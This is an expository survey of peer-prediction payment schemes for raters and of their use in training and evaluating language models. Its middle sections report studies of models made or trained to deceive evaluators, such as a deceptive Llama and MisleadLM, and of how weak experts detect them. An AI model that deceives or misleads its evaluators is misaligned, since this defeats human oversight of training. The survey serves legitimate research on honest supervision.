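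Now suppose a trusted friend had recommended him, so that she began at 95%. Even after bad service, she thinks another customer has a 0.67 probability of being happy. She would earn $0.87 on average by reporting bad service and $1.03 by reporting good service, so she conceals the bad service. Miller and colleagues suggest asking raters for such private beliefs, preferably before they see the product, and using each rater's initial belief to compute her payment. This would be a lot of extra work for someone who labels hundreds of responses a day.

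Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, removes the payer's need to know any probabilities. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. Let $\bar x_k$ be the actual share giving answer $k$, $\bar y_k$ the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for $k$, and $y_j$ the person's own prediction for answer $j$. Someone who answers $k$ scores

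$$\ln\frac{\bar x_k}{\bar y_k} \;+\; \alpha \sum_j \bar x_j \ln\frac{y_j}{\bar x_j}, \qquad \alpha > 0.$$

The sum on the right is a proper scoring rule for the prediction. Its maximum is zero, reached when the person predicts the shares exactly. The logarithm on the left rewards a person for giving an answer that is more common than people predicted.

Rewarding surprisingly common answers encourages honesty because people's own opinions affect their estimates of other people's. Happy customers expect 87% of others to be happy, while unhappy ones expect only 39%. A happy customer therefore thinks that the crowd, which includes some unhappy people, underestimates how many are happy. An unhappy customer likewise thinks it underestimates how many are unhappy, so each expects their own answer to be the surprisingly common one. With many honest customers, the left-hand part of the score is as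 follows.

| Answer | Score if the plumber is good | Score if the plumber is bad | Average expected by a happy customer | Average expected by an unhappy customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good service | 0.11 | −1.08 | 0.07 | −0.70 |
| Bad service | −0.42 | 0.56 | −0.38 | 0.25 |

The site never had to learn how many plumbers are good or how often they please their customers. The method therefore suits subjective opinions, where there may be no correct answer, and it lets a minority view score well. If 30% of people find a joke funny when the typical prediction was 20%, they each score ln(0.3/0.2), or about 0.41, while those in the majority each score about −0.13.

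But people must still share a starting belief, even though the site doesn't need to know it. Prelec's proof also requires an unlimited number of participants. Later versions work for small groups but still require predictions. Lehmann (2024) reviews two decades of these mechanisms and suggests that simple, intuitive ones may be easier to test and apply.

### Learning from many tasks

When raters label many similar responses, their labels show how common each answer is, so the raters don't have to predict it. Correlated agreement uses this to set payments. It pays a rater if her label for one response (the bonus task) matches her colleague's label for the same response, and charges her if it matches his label for a different response (the penalty task).

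In the opening example, two honest raters match 62.5% of the time on the same response. They match 54.5% of the time on different responses because both accept most responses. An honest rater therefore earns the difference, an average of 0.08 per bonus task. A rater who always says "acceptable" matches her colleague 65% of the time in both cases, so she earns nothing on average.

With more than two possible answers, or with raters of opposite tastes, it is less obvious which pairs of answers should count as a match. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) explain in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* that the mechanism counts any pair that occurs more often on the same task than on different tasks. The developer has to know or estimate those frequencies. Estimates from a limited number of tasks contain errors, so honesty is then only approximately the best choice.

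Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, found a rule that needs no estimates. Two raters label the same tasks, and the developer splits the tasks into two batches. For each batch, the developer counts how often each pair of answers occurs and puts the counts in a matrix, with one rater's answers as rows and the other's as columns. The payment is the product of the two matrices' determinants. When there are two possible answers, each determinant is the product of the two counts for agreement minus the product of the two counts for disagreement.

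Suppose each batch has ten tasks and the raters agree on eight, four for each answer. Both matrices are then

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 1 \\ 1 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \det = 4\cdot 4 - 1\cdot 1 = 15,$$

and the payment is 15 × 15 = 225. If the first rater gives the same answer every time, one row of each matrix is (5, 5) and the other is (0, 0). The determinants are zero, so she earns nothing. If she is honest but carelessly flips a fifth of her labels at random, her expected payment falls to 81.

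The proof rests on one property of determinants. Let $U$ be the matrix of probabilities for each pair of honest answers. A rater's strategy is a matrix $S$ whose entries are the chances that she reports each answer given what she really thinks. The probabilities for the reported answers are then $S^{\top}U$, and

$$\det(S^{\top}U) = \det(S)\,\det(U).$$

Each row of $S$ is a set of probabilities, so the determinant of $S$ is between −1 and 1, and no strategy can make the product larger in absolute value than honesty does. The two batches are independent, so the expected payment is proportional to the square of this product. The same argument holds if the colleague also misreports, so a rater who believes her colleague is lying still can't do better than honesty, which is a stronger guarantee than a truthful equilibrium. If the colleague's answers are unrelated to the tasks, though, any report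 earns her zero on average.

Squaring also removes the sign. A rater who flips every label turns each matrix into ((1, 4), (4, 1)), with a determinant of −15, and −15 times −15 is again 225. A rater who only wants her pay has no reason to do this, but one who wants to steer the model can reverse every judgement without losing pay, unless the developer knows enough about a few answers to notice.

### What exact rules cost

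Each batch needs at least as many tasks as there are possible answers, so the determinant rule needs only four tasks when there are two answers. Payments based on so few tasks are very noisy. If two raters agree 80% of the time, as in the example, and each batch has two tasks, an honest rater earns 1 about 10% of the time, loses 1 about 1% of the time and otherwise gets nothing. A developer who wanted to reward individual raters fairly would use many more tasks.

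*Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (Kong, 2026) shows that no other exact rule can work with fewer than $2n$ tasks, where $n$ is the number of possible answers. A five-point scale therefore needs at least ten tasks. The theorem covers every payment rule that pays zero on average for unrelated reports and never rewards a rater for randomly distorting her own answers. If one rater uses a five-point scale and the other gives thumbs up or down, any such rule pays the rater with the longer scale nothing on average, however many tasks they share.

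With three or more answers, exact rules can also pay nothing for useful judgements. Suppose raters can say "good", "bad" or "unsure", and the nine pairs of answers occur in the proportions

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 & 2 \\ 1 & 3 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Honest raters earn nothing on average here, even though they clearly tend to agree about what is good and bad, because the "unsure" row is the average of the other two and so the determinant is zero. Kong's 2026 paper proves that every exact rule for two raters with the same answers has this flaw. Developers who let raters declare a tie would do better with an approximate rule, or could leave the tie option out of the payment.

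All of these results assume that the tasks look alike in advance and that raters don't communicate. The 2019 proof also assumes that each rater treats every task in the same way. According to the 2026 paper, more recent work allows a rater to treat tasks differently, as long as the other raters still treat them all the same way.

### Raters who care about more than average pay

The guarantees so far concern expected pay. That is enough for a rater who earns a dollar for every point, but many employers pay a bonus above some threshold or stop hiring raters who score below one. Under those rules, a rater may prefer a strategy with a lower average score but a better chance of a high one.

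Zhang and colleagues show how this breaks the peer truth serum, which scores a matching answer in inverse proportion to how common that answer is. If 75% of customers are happy, as in the plumber example, a match on good service scores 1.33 and a match on bad service scores 4. An honest customer averages 1.48, while one who always reports bad service averages only 1. But the honest customer has a 15% chance of scoring 4, compared with 25% for the one who always reports bad service, so a customer who needs a score of 4 does better by lying.

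They propose a stronger guarantee, stochastic dominance, which requires an honest rater to be at least as likely as a dishonest one to reach any given level of pay. Honesty is then best for anyone who prefers more pay to less. A developer can achieve this by turning scores into chances of winning a fixed prize. An average score of 1.48 out of 4 becomes a 37% chance, and an average of 1 becomes a 25% chance. With a single prize, there is only one threshold to reach, so a higher average score always gives a better chance of reaching it. Miller and colleagues had already suggested lottery tickets for raters who dislike risk.

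Lotteries add luck to the payments, so pay depends less closely on effort. Splitting the tasks into groups and holding a separate lottery for each group partly restores the link. For questions with two possible answers, Zhang and colleagues propose a better method called enforced agreement. The developer fixes in advance how many times each answer may appear. If a rater gives one answer too often, the developer flips randomly chosen labels until the counts are right, and then pays for agreement.

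In the opening example, suppose the developer enforces equal numbers of "acceptable" and "unacceptable" labels over a long list of responses. A rater who accepts everything has half her labels flipped at random, so she matches an honest colleague 50% of the time. An honest rater also has some of her "acceptable" labels flipped, but she still matches that colleague about 56% of the time. Under plain agreement, the rater who accepts everything scored higher than the honest one. With more than two answers, enforced agreement still makes honesty best on average, but it no longer has the stronger guarantee.

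### Paying for comparisons

Preference data for reward models don't fit the assumption that tasks are interchangeable, because knowing whether A beats B and whether B beats C helps predict whether A beats C. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) bases a payment on this connection.

They use three raters and three responses. Rater 1 compares A with B, rater 2 compares C with B, and rater 3 compares C with A. Each report $s$ is 1 if the rater prefers the first response named and −1 if she prefers the second. Rater 1 earns

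$$s_1 s_2 - s_1 s_3,$$

a bonus for matching rater 2 and a penalty for matching rater 3. If she prefers A to B, then A is probably strong and B is probably weak. C is therefore more likely to beat B than to beat A, and she should expect her report to match rater 2's more often than rater 3's.

In effect, the payment rewards her for completing a consistent ranking. If the others report that A beats C and C beats B, she earns 2 for saying that A beats B and loses 2 for saying the opposite. If they report that C beats both or loses to both, their reports don't imply an order between A and B, and she earns nothing.

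For instance, suppose the true rewards are 1, 0 and −1, in an order nobody knows, and raters choose according to the Bradley-Terry model. On average, rater 1 earns 0.33 if she answers honestly, earns 0 if she clicks at random, and loses 0.33 if she reverses her judgement.

Chen and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy pays more. Their proof covers any model, such as Bradley-Terry, in which if response A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C by an even clearer margin. Each rater has to judge only one pair, but the developer needs the two linked comparisons for every pair, which multiplies the number of comparisons by up to six. The payments still favoured honesty on data on sushi and music preferences, which don't fit the assumptions perfectly.

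### Paying for rankings

When raters rank several responses at once, *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) rewards them simply for agreeing with each other. A rater gains a point for each pair of responses that she and a colleague put in the same order, and loses a point for each pair they put in opposite orders. Four responses form six pairs, so a rater whose ranking differs from her colleague's on one pair earns 5 − 1 = 4 points.

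Rewarding agreement failed for the labels "acceptable" and "unacceptable" because raters could expect one label to be more popular before reading the response. When raters instead rank two responses, A and B, they have no reason before reading them to expect colleagues to prefer either one. If a rater then finds A better, a colleague is more likely than not to agree, so her honest ranking is also her best guess at his.

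This scheme also has the stochastic dominance guarantee. Any dishonest ranking can be turned into the honest one by repeatedly swapping neighbouring responses that are in the wrong order. Each swap changes only one comparison with each colleague, and each colleague is more likely to agree with the corrected order than with the old one. Every swap therefore improves the chance of reaching any given score.

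Raters could still all submit the same arbitrary order, such as the order on the screen, but the developer can prevent this by shuffling the responses separately for each rater. In simulations and on the sushi data, the payments tracked the quality of raters' rankings more closely than payments from the other mechanisms tested. But this mechanism requires at least two people to rank the same responses, which the three-rater payment doesn't.

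Peer prediction doesn't have to be limited to people, and *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies it to the answers of language models.

### What raters share besides their judgement

All of these payments reward whatever raters have in common, and the theorems assume that this is their judgement of quality. But two raters who always favour the longer response, without reading either, may agree on every task. Under the determinant rule, both matrices could then be ((5, 0), (0, 5)), which pays 625 instead of the 225 for careful reading. This doesn't contradict the proof, which covers only strategies based on a rater's judgement of each task, not on length. Superficial features like length are a serious temptation because they are less noisy than honest judgements of difficult responses.

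Raters with unusual tastes face the reverse problem. Suppose 70% of raters want detailed responses and 30% want brief ones, and the two groups' rewards for three responses are exact opposites. In the numerical example for the three-rater payment, an honest rater who prefers brevity loses 0.13 on average. If she knows that most colleagues want detail, she can earn 0.13 by pretending to agree. If she doesn't know, she stays honest and is paid less than her colleagues for equally careful work.

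A rater whose taste differs from her colleague's does better under the determinant rule. If they consistently disagree, both determinants are negative and their product is positive, so she earns as much as someone who consistently agrees. She loses out only if her taste is unrelated to his, for example if she judges accuracy and he judges tone. Miller and colleagues propose sorting raters into types based on their past ratings, so that an action fan's rating of a film isn't used to predict the next viewer's rating as if everyone shared that taste. A developer would need a long record for each rater to do this.

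### Raters with a stake in the outcome

Peer prediction can also restrain raters who want to steer the model, but only if lying loses them more pay than they gain from the result. In the plumber example, honesty earns a rater $1 more than lying. A rival plumber who would gain $50 from a bad review will therefore lie unless the site multiplies its prices by more than 50, to over $77 and $131. Miller and colleagues point out that such large payments may also lead raters to put more effort into each judgement than it is worth.

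The site doesn't know which customers are rivals, so it has to offer everyone the same prices. Suppose a company would gain $10 from each comparison it slants. At the plumber example's rates, a developer would have to pay more than $14 on average for every honest report, or $1.4 million for 100,000 comparisons. The developer could deduct a fixed amount from each payment without changing the incentives, but honest raters would then sometimes owe money because a colleague disagreed.

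A single label changes the model so little, though, that a gap of a few cents may be enough for an ordinary rater with mild political preferences.

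## Has peer prediction improved the training of language models?

Peer prediction needs no money when the evaluators are language models, because a developer can train a model on the score, which makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers have done this with models of up to 8 billion parameters. The training repaired a model that they had made deceptive and, in other tests, raised accuracy in mathematics by a few points. It is much less clear that the incentive to be honest caused these gains.

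### Scoring an answer by what it predicts

A talk on *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* introduces the idea with a puzzle about how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. The answer is four, because going around the circle adds a turn, but many people say three because the larger circumference is three times the smaller. Someone who knows the right answer can also guess that others will say three, but someone who says three is unlikely to guess that anyone will say four.

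In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen turn this into a score. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. A separate model, the expert, estimates the probability of participant $t$'s answer $A_t$, first from the question alone and then after reading participant $s$'s answer $A_s$. Participant $s$ earns the increase in log probability, added up over all the other participants and all the experts:

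$$S_s = \sum_{t \ne s}\sum_{j}\big[\log \Pr\nolimits_j(A_t \mid A_s) - \log \Pr\nolimits_j(A_t)\big].$$

An answer that raises the expert's probability for another participant's answer from 20% to 50% scores ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.92. A misleading answer that lowers that probability from 20% to 10% scores about −0.69. The expert can be much weaker than the participants because it only has to predict what they will write, not judge whether they are right.

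The first theorem assumes that participants and experts have the same beliefs about how the answers are related. Honesty is then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected score. An honest participant's expected score from each pairing is the mutual information between the two answers, which measures how much one reveals about the other. Changing an answer without learning anything new can't increase this mutual information.

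Models trained on different data may not share beliefs. The second theorem therefore assumes that each participant's and each expert's beliefs are an independent draw from one population. With probability at least $1-\delta$, no one can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by lying to honest peers, provided that the number of participants and the number of experts are both at least

$$\frac{16(I+L)}{\varepsilon}\,\log\!\Big(\frac{I+L}{\varepsilon}+\frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\delta}\Big).$$

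Here $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible answers, $I$ limits how far one answer can shift the log probability of another, and $L$ limits how far two members' log probabilities can differ. With $I = L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and four possible answers, the developer needs about 1,500 participants and 1,500 experts. If the answers can be any text of up to about 1,000 characters, the number rises to 1.6 million. The training test used four participants and one expert, so we can conclude little about that test from this theorem.

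Both theorems are also about incentives, not ranking. By Bayes' rule, $A_s$ raises the probability of $A_t$ by the same factor as $A_t$ raises the probability of $A_s$, so if an expert with consistent probabilities compares only two participants, they always get equal scores. A participant that lies lowers its own expected score and its honest partner's by the same amount. With more participants, the one that lies stands out only if its answers are less closely related to the others' answers than those are to one another. The theorems therefore don't explain why a developer could use the score to pick the better of two answers.

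### Repairing a deceptive model

For the training test, Qiu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then tried to restore its accuracy without using any correct answers.

To do this, they used 37,079 questions in 85 subjects, from mathematics to law. Four copies of the original Llama answered the questions, one of them under instructions to give false but convincing answers. The expert was SmolLM-135M, about a sixtieth of Llama's size. For each question, the researchers paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. They trained the damaged model on 120,000 such pairs with direct preference optimisation, a method that makes a model favour the better answer in each pair without fitting a separate reward model.

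The model regained most of its lost accuracy. It regained less when a language model judge had ranked the answers by quality, even though one of the two judges, Mistral-7B, was about 50 times larger than the expert.

The same training barely changed an undamaged Llama, so the method repaired a damaged model without improving a good one. The repair may also have been fairly easy, because three of every four candidate answers came from the honest original and the expert mostly had to pick out the one that differed. A rule that favoured the answer most like the others might have done nearly as well, but the training test compared peer prediction only with judges.

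The researchers also fixed the pairs in advance, so no model could adapt to the score. The theorems are about models that do adapt. A harder test would score the model's new answers after each round of training and check whether it found dishonest ways to raise its score.

### Telling honest answers from deceptive ones

Qiu and colleagues also used the scores to compare models without training them. Among Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, the larger ones tended to score higher, even though the expert had only 7 billion.

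They then compared honest and deceptive versions of the same model. When the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the size of the judge, the judge's scores predicted honesty worse than random guessing. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert, and it tended to work better as the size gap grew. The proposed explanation is that an expert that can answer the question itself gains little from a participant's answer. A weak expert has to rely on that answer, so an honest answer helps it more and a false answer hurts it more.

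Most of the deceptive models were ordinary models instructed to deceive. Qiu and colleagues also tested a more realistic case, MisleadLM, which had learned to mislead evaluators through RLHF, and found the same trend.

Another test used correlation to measure whether the scores predict correct answers, with 1 being a perfect correlation. The participating models had between 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters.

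| Size of expert or judge | Correlation of peer prediction score with correctness | Correlation of judge's score with correctness |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With an expert of 3 or 7 billion parameters, answers with higher peer prediction scores were slightly more likely to be wrong. The largest judge did best of all, so a developer who has a trustworthy judge about as capable as the models would probably do better to use that judge directly.

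Qiu and colleagues attribute the low values to the statistic, because correlations between a continuous score and a right-or-wrong label tend to be low. That can't explain the negative values, and it probably explains only part of the low positive ones, because the correlation would be 0.87 if half the answers were right and an evenly spread score separated them perfectly from the wrong ones.

The choice of expert also affects the results, and the expert's size doesn't predict how. In one test, an honest and a deceptive copy of Qwen2.5-7B answered the same questions. The honest copy scored higher on 80% of them with an expert of 0.5 billion parameters, 77% with 1.5 billion, 44% with 3 billion and 74% with 7 billion. All four experts were Qwen2.5 models. In theory, two participants should tie, so these differences must come from how the experts process text. Qiu and colleagues sensibly recommend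 trying several experts on questions with known answers before choosing one.

The results vary even more between subjects. The correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.82 in biology and 0.75 in physics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suggest this may be because models' beliefs differ less in the sciences. The method did best in subjects where developers can often check the answers anyway, and did badly in the humanities, where a substitute for checking would be most useful.

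Computing time is less of an obstacle. Scoring two models with 8 billion parameters on all 37,000 questions takes 20 to 80 hours on one graphics processor, while a judge takes 10 to 30 hours for one such model. But the number of predictions grows with the square of the number of participants, so the large pools in the second theorem would take a very large amount of computing time.

### Peer Elicitation Games

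*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies peer prediction to the judges instead. One model, the generator, answers a question, and three others, the discriminators, each classify the answer as correct or incorrect. The determinant rule from the previous section scores every pair of discriminators on batches of eight questions, and each discriminator shifts its probabilities towards reports that score better. After ten rounds, the discriminators' majority verdict becomes the generator's target.

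The generator was Qwen2.5-7B, and the discriminators were a second copy of it and two DeepSeek models of similar size. Chen and colleagues describe the method as training-free because it adjusts the models' probabilities for the questions at hand and leaves the models unchanged. It therefore improves the answers to those questions but presumably wouldn't make the models better at answering the next set. The adjustments took under 20 seconds per benchmark.

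The benchmarks were two sets of school science questions (ARC), an exam in many subjects (MMLU) and a set of very hard science questions (GPQA). The competing methods ranked answers in other ways, such as by the probability a model gives them, and also combined the three models by majority vote. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Benchmark | Best competing method | Best discriminator before | Majority of discriminators before | Best discriminator after | Majority after |
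|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 88.6 | 90.4 | 84.2 | 91.7 | 91.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 78.0 | 82.9 | 70.7 | 86.2 | 87.0 |
| MMLU | 60.0 | 62.7 | 50.8 | 69.0 | 70.7 |
| GPQA | 18.1 | 17.4 | 9.2 | 23.7 | 22.5 |

Chen and colleagues emphasise the improvement over the best competing method, which is about 11 points on MMLU and 9 on ARC-Challenge. But on both benchmarks, one discriminator on its own beat every competing method. Compared with that discriminator, the game gained 8 points on MMLU and 4 on ARC-Challenge. On GPQA, the final accuracy of 22.5% is still below the 25% expected from random guessing on four-option questions.

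Nearly all the improvement came from the rounds of adjustment, in which the weaker discriminators caught up. On MMLU, the accuracy of the two DeepSeek models rose from 42% and 46% to 69%. Majority voting contributed little. Before the game, the vote was less accurate than the best discriminator on every benchmark, because two weak models could outvote a strong one. After the game, the vote beat the best discriminator by at most 1.7 points, and on GPQA it was a point worse.

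It is harder to tell whether the models caught up because the determinant score rewards honesty or because it pulls each model towards its peers. The closest comparison is an earlier method, the consensus game, which rewards a generator and one discriminator for agreeing with each other. It scored 59.7% on MMLU, but it differs from Peer Elicitation Games in other ways besides the reward. A cleaner test would keep the three discriminators and the adjustments, but replace the determinant score with a point for every match.

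An example in the paper shows that the pull towards peers can lead discriminators to the wrong verdict. The generator gave a wrong explanation for the cracks in the ice of Europa, a moon of Jupiter. Two of the three discriminators correctly rejected it at first, but all three accepted it after the game. Over the eight questions in that example, the number of correct verdicts still rose from five to six.

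### When models share mistakes

Peer prediction can reward shared mistakes, so the argument for Peer Elicitation Games depends on discriminators making independent errors given the truth. Chen and colleagues consider this assumption natural because the models run separately. But *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) found that models that run separately have often learned the same misconceptions.

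They polled five models with 4 to 235 billion parameters on questions about facts, common sense, expert knowledge and future events, asking each model every question 25 times. They tried five ways of combining the answers, including the Surprisingly Popular rule, which, like Prelec's truth serum, favors the answer that is more common than the models predicted. No rule was reliably more accurate than asking once. On a set of expert-level yes-or-no questions, reversing the Surprisingly Popular rule's choices would have given 80% correct answers. Some models agreed more often than chance when asked to pick a letter after reading a string of random characters.

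Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested polling, not training, so their results don't contradict those for the repaired Llama. They do suggest why peer prediction scores and accuracy diverged on general knowledge. If several models have learned the same myth, an answer that repeats it predicts the other models' answers well.

In mathematics, wrong answers can be more scattered, so agreement is better evidence that an answer is correct. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used agreement across different models to choose among 12 answers from Qwen3-235B, a much larger model than any in the training tests. On the benchmark with the largest gain, this picked a correct answer 56.7% of the time, compared with 36.7% for Qwen3-235B's most common answer. The method does not reward the models and has no theorem guaranteeing honesty, so a gain from comparing several models is not in itself evidence for an incentive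 scheme.

Liu's *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?* compares the truth serum with majority voting. Four language models judged 871 code review items, and every version of the serum was about one point less accurate than a majority vote. The serum gave better estimates of how likely each verdict was to be right, with calibration errors 21% to 32% lower. Liu objects that language models aren't strategic agents and that they share much of their training data. The first objection matters less when the score is a training reward, because training moves a model towards whatever scores well, whether or not the model has motives. The second objection applies to every method in this section.

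### A later training test

*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best comparison so far between a peer prediction score and voting, because the study changed the models' weights and also trained a version on majority votes. Three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters answered mathematics questions in turn, each reading the earlier answers. The last answer served as the reference. Each earlier answer was scored by how much it raised the probability that the model that wrote it would produce the reference, and the score determined how strongly that model learned from the question.

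Accuracy rose by an average of 3.2 percentage points across three models and three benchmarks. Training on answers that matched the majority vote raised accuracy by only 0.5 points. Models with 3 to 8 billion parameters improved by similar amounts.

This is evidence that the method adds something to voting, but it isn't evidence about honesty. A high score makes a model's update smaller instead of rewarding a better answer, on the reasoning that an answer in line with the reference needs less correction. The published formula doesn't quite match this reasoning, because it trains each model to repeat its own answer, and does so most strongly when the answer predicted the reference badly. The gains may therefore come mainly from the turns in which a model sees the others' work, writes the last answer and learns from it. Feng and colleagues also trained on the questions they later used for testing,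 without the correct answers, and left testing on new questions to future work.

Longer training on such signals could make a model collapse. *Co-rewarding*, by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, reports that this often happens to models trained on rewards they generate themselves, because they learn to give answers that are consistent with one another but wrong. None of the peer prediction tests used long enough training, or a strong enough model, to show whether comparing several models prevents this. No one seems to have published an attempt to repeat the Llama repair or Peer Elicitation Games with models close to today's best.

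The incentive itself may matter more when the scores affect people, who, unlike a model with fixed weights, can change what they write in response. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang et al., 2026) uses peer prediction to decide which sources a language model should rely on when it writes a summary. The system splits a draft into claims, identifies each source's position on every claim, scores the sources for informative agreement, and drops the unreliable ones before rewriting. This made the summaries more accurate, and it gives publishers who want a place in the summary a reason to be accurate.

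## What survives when evaluators collude?

A strategyproof rule guarantees that no evaluator gains by misreporting alone. The guarantee doesn't cover two raters who agree on their labels beforehand, or one person who runs forty accounts. Guarding against coalitions requires the stronger condition of group strategyproofness, under which no joint misreport benefits every member.

### Medians

The one-dimensional median meets this condition. Suppose an odd number of raters have single-peaked preferences, honest reports by the coalition would give the median $m$, and the coalition wants a higher result. Any member whose ideal is $m$ or lower would lose from the change, so a coalition that harms none of its members can only contain raters with ideals above $m$. But more than half the reports are at $m$ or below, and they all come from outsiders. Those reports don't change, so the median can't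 rise above $m$. The same argument in reverse rules out a lower result. Phantom votes don't affect the proof, because they are fixed, like the outsiders' reports.

*Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* credits Moulin with the result that, for single-peaked preferences, every strategyproof rule is also group strategyproof. Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2026), in *Obvious group manipulations in voting*, point out that on other restricted sets of preferences, a rule can be strategyproof without being group strategyproof.

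A coalition of more than half the raters can put the median anywhere by all reporting the same number. The theorem only implies that some member will be worse off. With ideals of 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9, the three highest raters can all report 7 and move the median from 5 to 7. This brings the median 2 closer to the ideals of the raters at 7 and 9, and 2 further from the ideal of the rater at 5. If each unit of distance is worth a dollar to all three, the two who gain can pay the third $3 in total and still come out 50 cents ahead each. Group strategyproofness therefore only protects against coalitions that can't make side payments.

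The coordinate-wise median isn't group strategyproof, even without side payments. El-Mhamdi and colleagues credit this finding to Sui and Boutilier. In the earlier budget example, three departments have ideals of (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). If they report these honestly, the median is (0, 0, 0), at a straight-line distance of 1 from each ideal. If all three report (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), that becomes the median, and the distance falls to 0.82 for each department.

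This gain depends on how the departments measure loss. If each adds up the absolute differences instead, the agreement raises every department's loss from 1 to 1.33. The coordinate-wise median minimises the total of those differences, so no agreement can make every department better off under that measure. In the straight-line case, the collusion is welcome because the honest result leaves the whole budget unspent.

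The geometric median limits what a minority can do. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite a proof that no colluding minority can move it arbitrarily far, and the idea of equal pulls gives a simple bound. Suppose all honest reports lie within distance $r$ of some point, and a share $\alpha$ of the raters collude. At the geometric median, the colluders' combined pull must balance the honest raters' pull, so its distance from that point is at most

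$$r\,\frac{1-\alpha}{\sqrt{1-2\alpha}}.$$

This is $1.06\,r$ when a quarter of raters collude, $1.34\,r$ for 40% and $3.6\,r$ for 49%. At half, the bound disappears.

### Trading votes

When raters vote on several issues, they can trade votes. Suppose three raters decide two issues by majority, and their gains if each issue passes are as follows.

| | Issue x | Issue y | Total if all are honest | Total after the deal |
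|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | +10 | −1 | 0 | +9 |
| Rater 2 | −1 | +10 | 0 | +9 |
| Rater 3 | −12 | −12 | 0 | −24 |

When the raters vote honestly, both issues fail two to one. If raters 1 and 2 agree to vote for both issues, both pass. This deal lowers the total by 6, but it would raise the total by 8 if rater 3 lost only 5 on each issue.

The deal is fragile because voting by issues is strategyproof for each rater alone, as Wojtowicz and colleagues proved. Once rater 2 has voted for x, rater 1 does best to vote against y and get 10 instead of 9. Under any strategyproof rule, a colluder never does worse by secretly returning to honest reporting, so colluders need a way to check each other's reports. A developer can make that checking harder by keeping individual labels secret, even from the vendor.

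A deal also needs enough votes to change the result. If 1,001 raters split 600 to 401, the minority has to win over 100 opponents. The median of fitted feature weights is also vulnerable to such deals, because it amounts to a majority vote on each feature. With only one question and two possible answers, a majority vote is group strategyproof, since everyone who wants to change the result is already voting for the change.

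Drawing one rater at random doesn't prevent raters from making deals either. In the earlier example with ten private favourites and a shared second choice, if the raters report honestly, each gets a good response about a tenth of the time. If all ten name the shared choice, they get a good response every time. This counts as collusion under the formal definition, but a developer should welcome it.

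A coalition may not know how everyone else will vote, so Arribillaga and colleagues ask which joint misreports it can recognise as profitable just from the outcomes each report leaves possible. Suppose 101 raters each name a favourite and the most popular response wins. If 26 raters prefer A, then B, and 25 prefer B, then A, all 51 may want to avoid C, which could win with the other 50 votes if they vote honestly. If all 51 name A instead, C cannot win however the others vote.

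Arribillaga and colleagues prove that if a rule always picks a response ranked first by more than half the raters, no coalition of fewer than half the raters has an obvious manipulation. This result covers the Copeland rule. With an odd number of raters and at least three responses, some coalition with a bare majority always has one. When raters vote separately on several issues, a simple majority on each issue gives more protection than any other fixed quota.

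### Payments that colluders lower for each other

VCG charges depend on the losses that other evaluators report, so colluders can lower each other's charges. Suppose raters 1 and 2 each value response $b$ at 1, rater 3 values response $a$ at 5, and all other values are 0. Response $a$ wins if everyone reports honestly. If only rater 1 lies, claiming that $b$ is worth 6 to her, $b$ wins by 7 to 5, but she pays 4 for something worth 1. If rater 2 also claims 6, $b$ wins by 12 to 5. It would still win by 6 to 5 if either colluder were removed, so neither pays anything. The total true value of the selected response falls from 5 to 2.

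Normalising the scores and verifying group sizes limit this trick but don't prevent it. For example, suppose three groups of equal size face the payments with a drift penalty, where $\beta = 0.5$ and the starting model gives two responses equally often. Groups 1 and 2 have true rewards of (1, 0.5), and group 3 has (0, 1). Group 1 or 2 exaggerates by reporting (1, 0).

| Reports | Chance of first response | Group 1's value | Group 1's charge | Left after paying |
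|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 50.0% | 0.750 | 0.060 | 0.690 |
| Only group 1 exaggerates | 73.1% | 0.866 | 0.231 | 0.634 |
| Groups 1 and 2 exaggerate | 88.1% | 0.940 | 0.164 | 0.776 |

Group 1 loses if it exaggerates alone but gains if group 2 also misreports, because group 2's false report makes the move towards the first response look less harmful. Group 3's value falls from 0.50 to 0.12.

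Auction researchers have studied such coalitions for longer. *Designing Coalition-Proof Reverse Auctions over Continuous Goods* (2017) gives an example in which two sellers honestly ask $100 and $400, and the buyer's alternative to using both costs $600. VCG pays the sellers $200 and $500. If both ask for nothing, each receives $600, so the buyer pays $1,200 for something it could have had for $600. A developer who buys preference data from several vendors using VCG payments would face the same risk.

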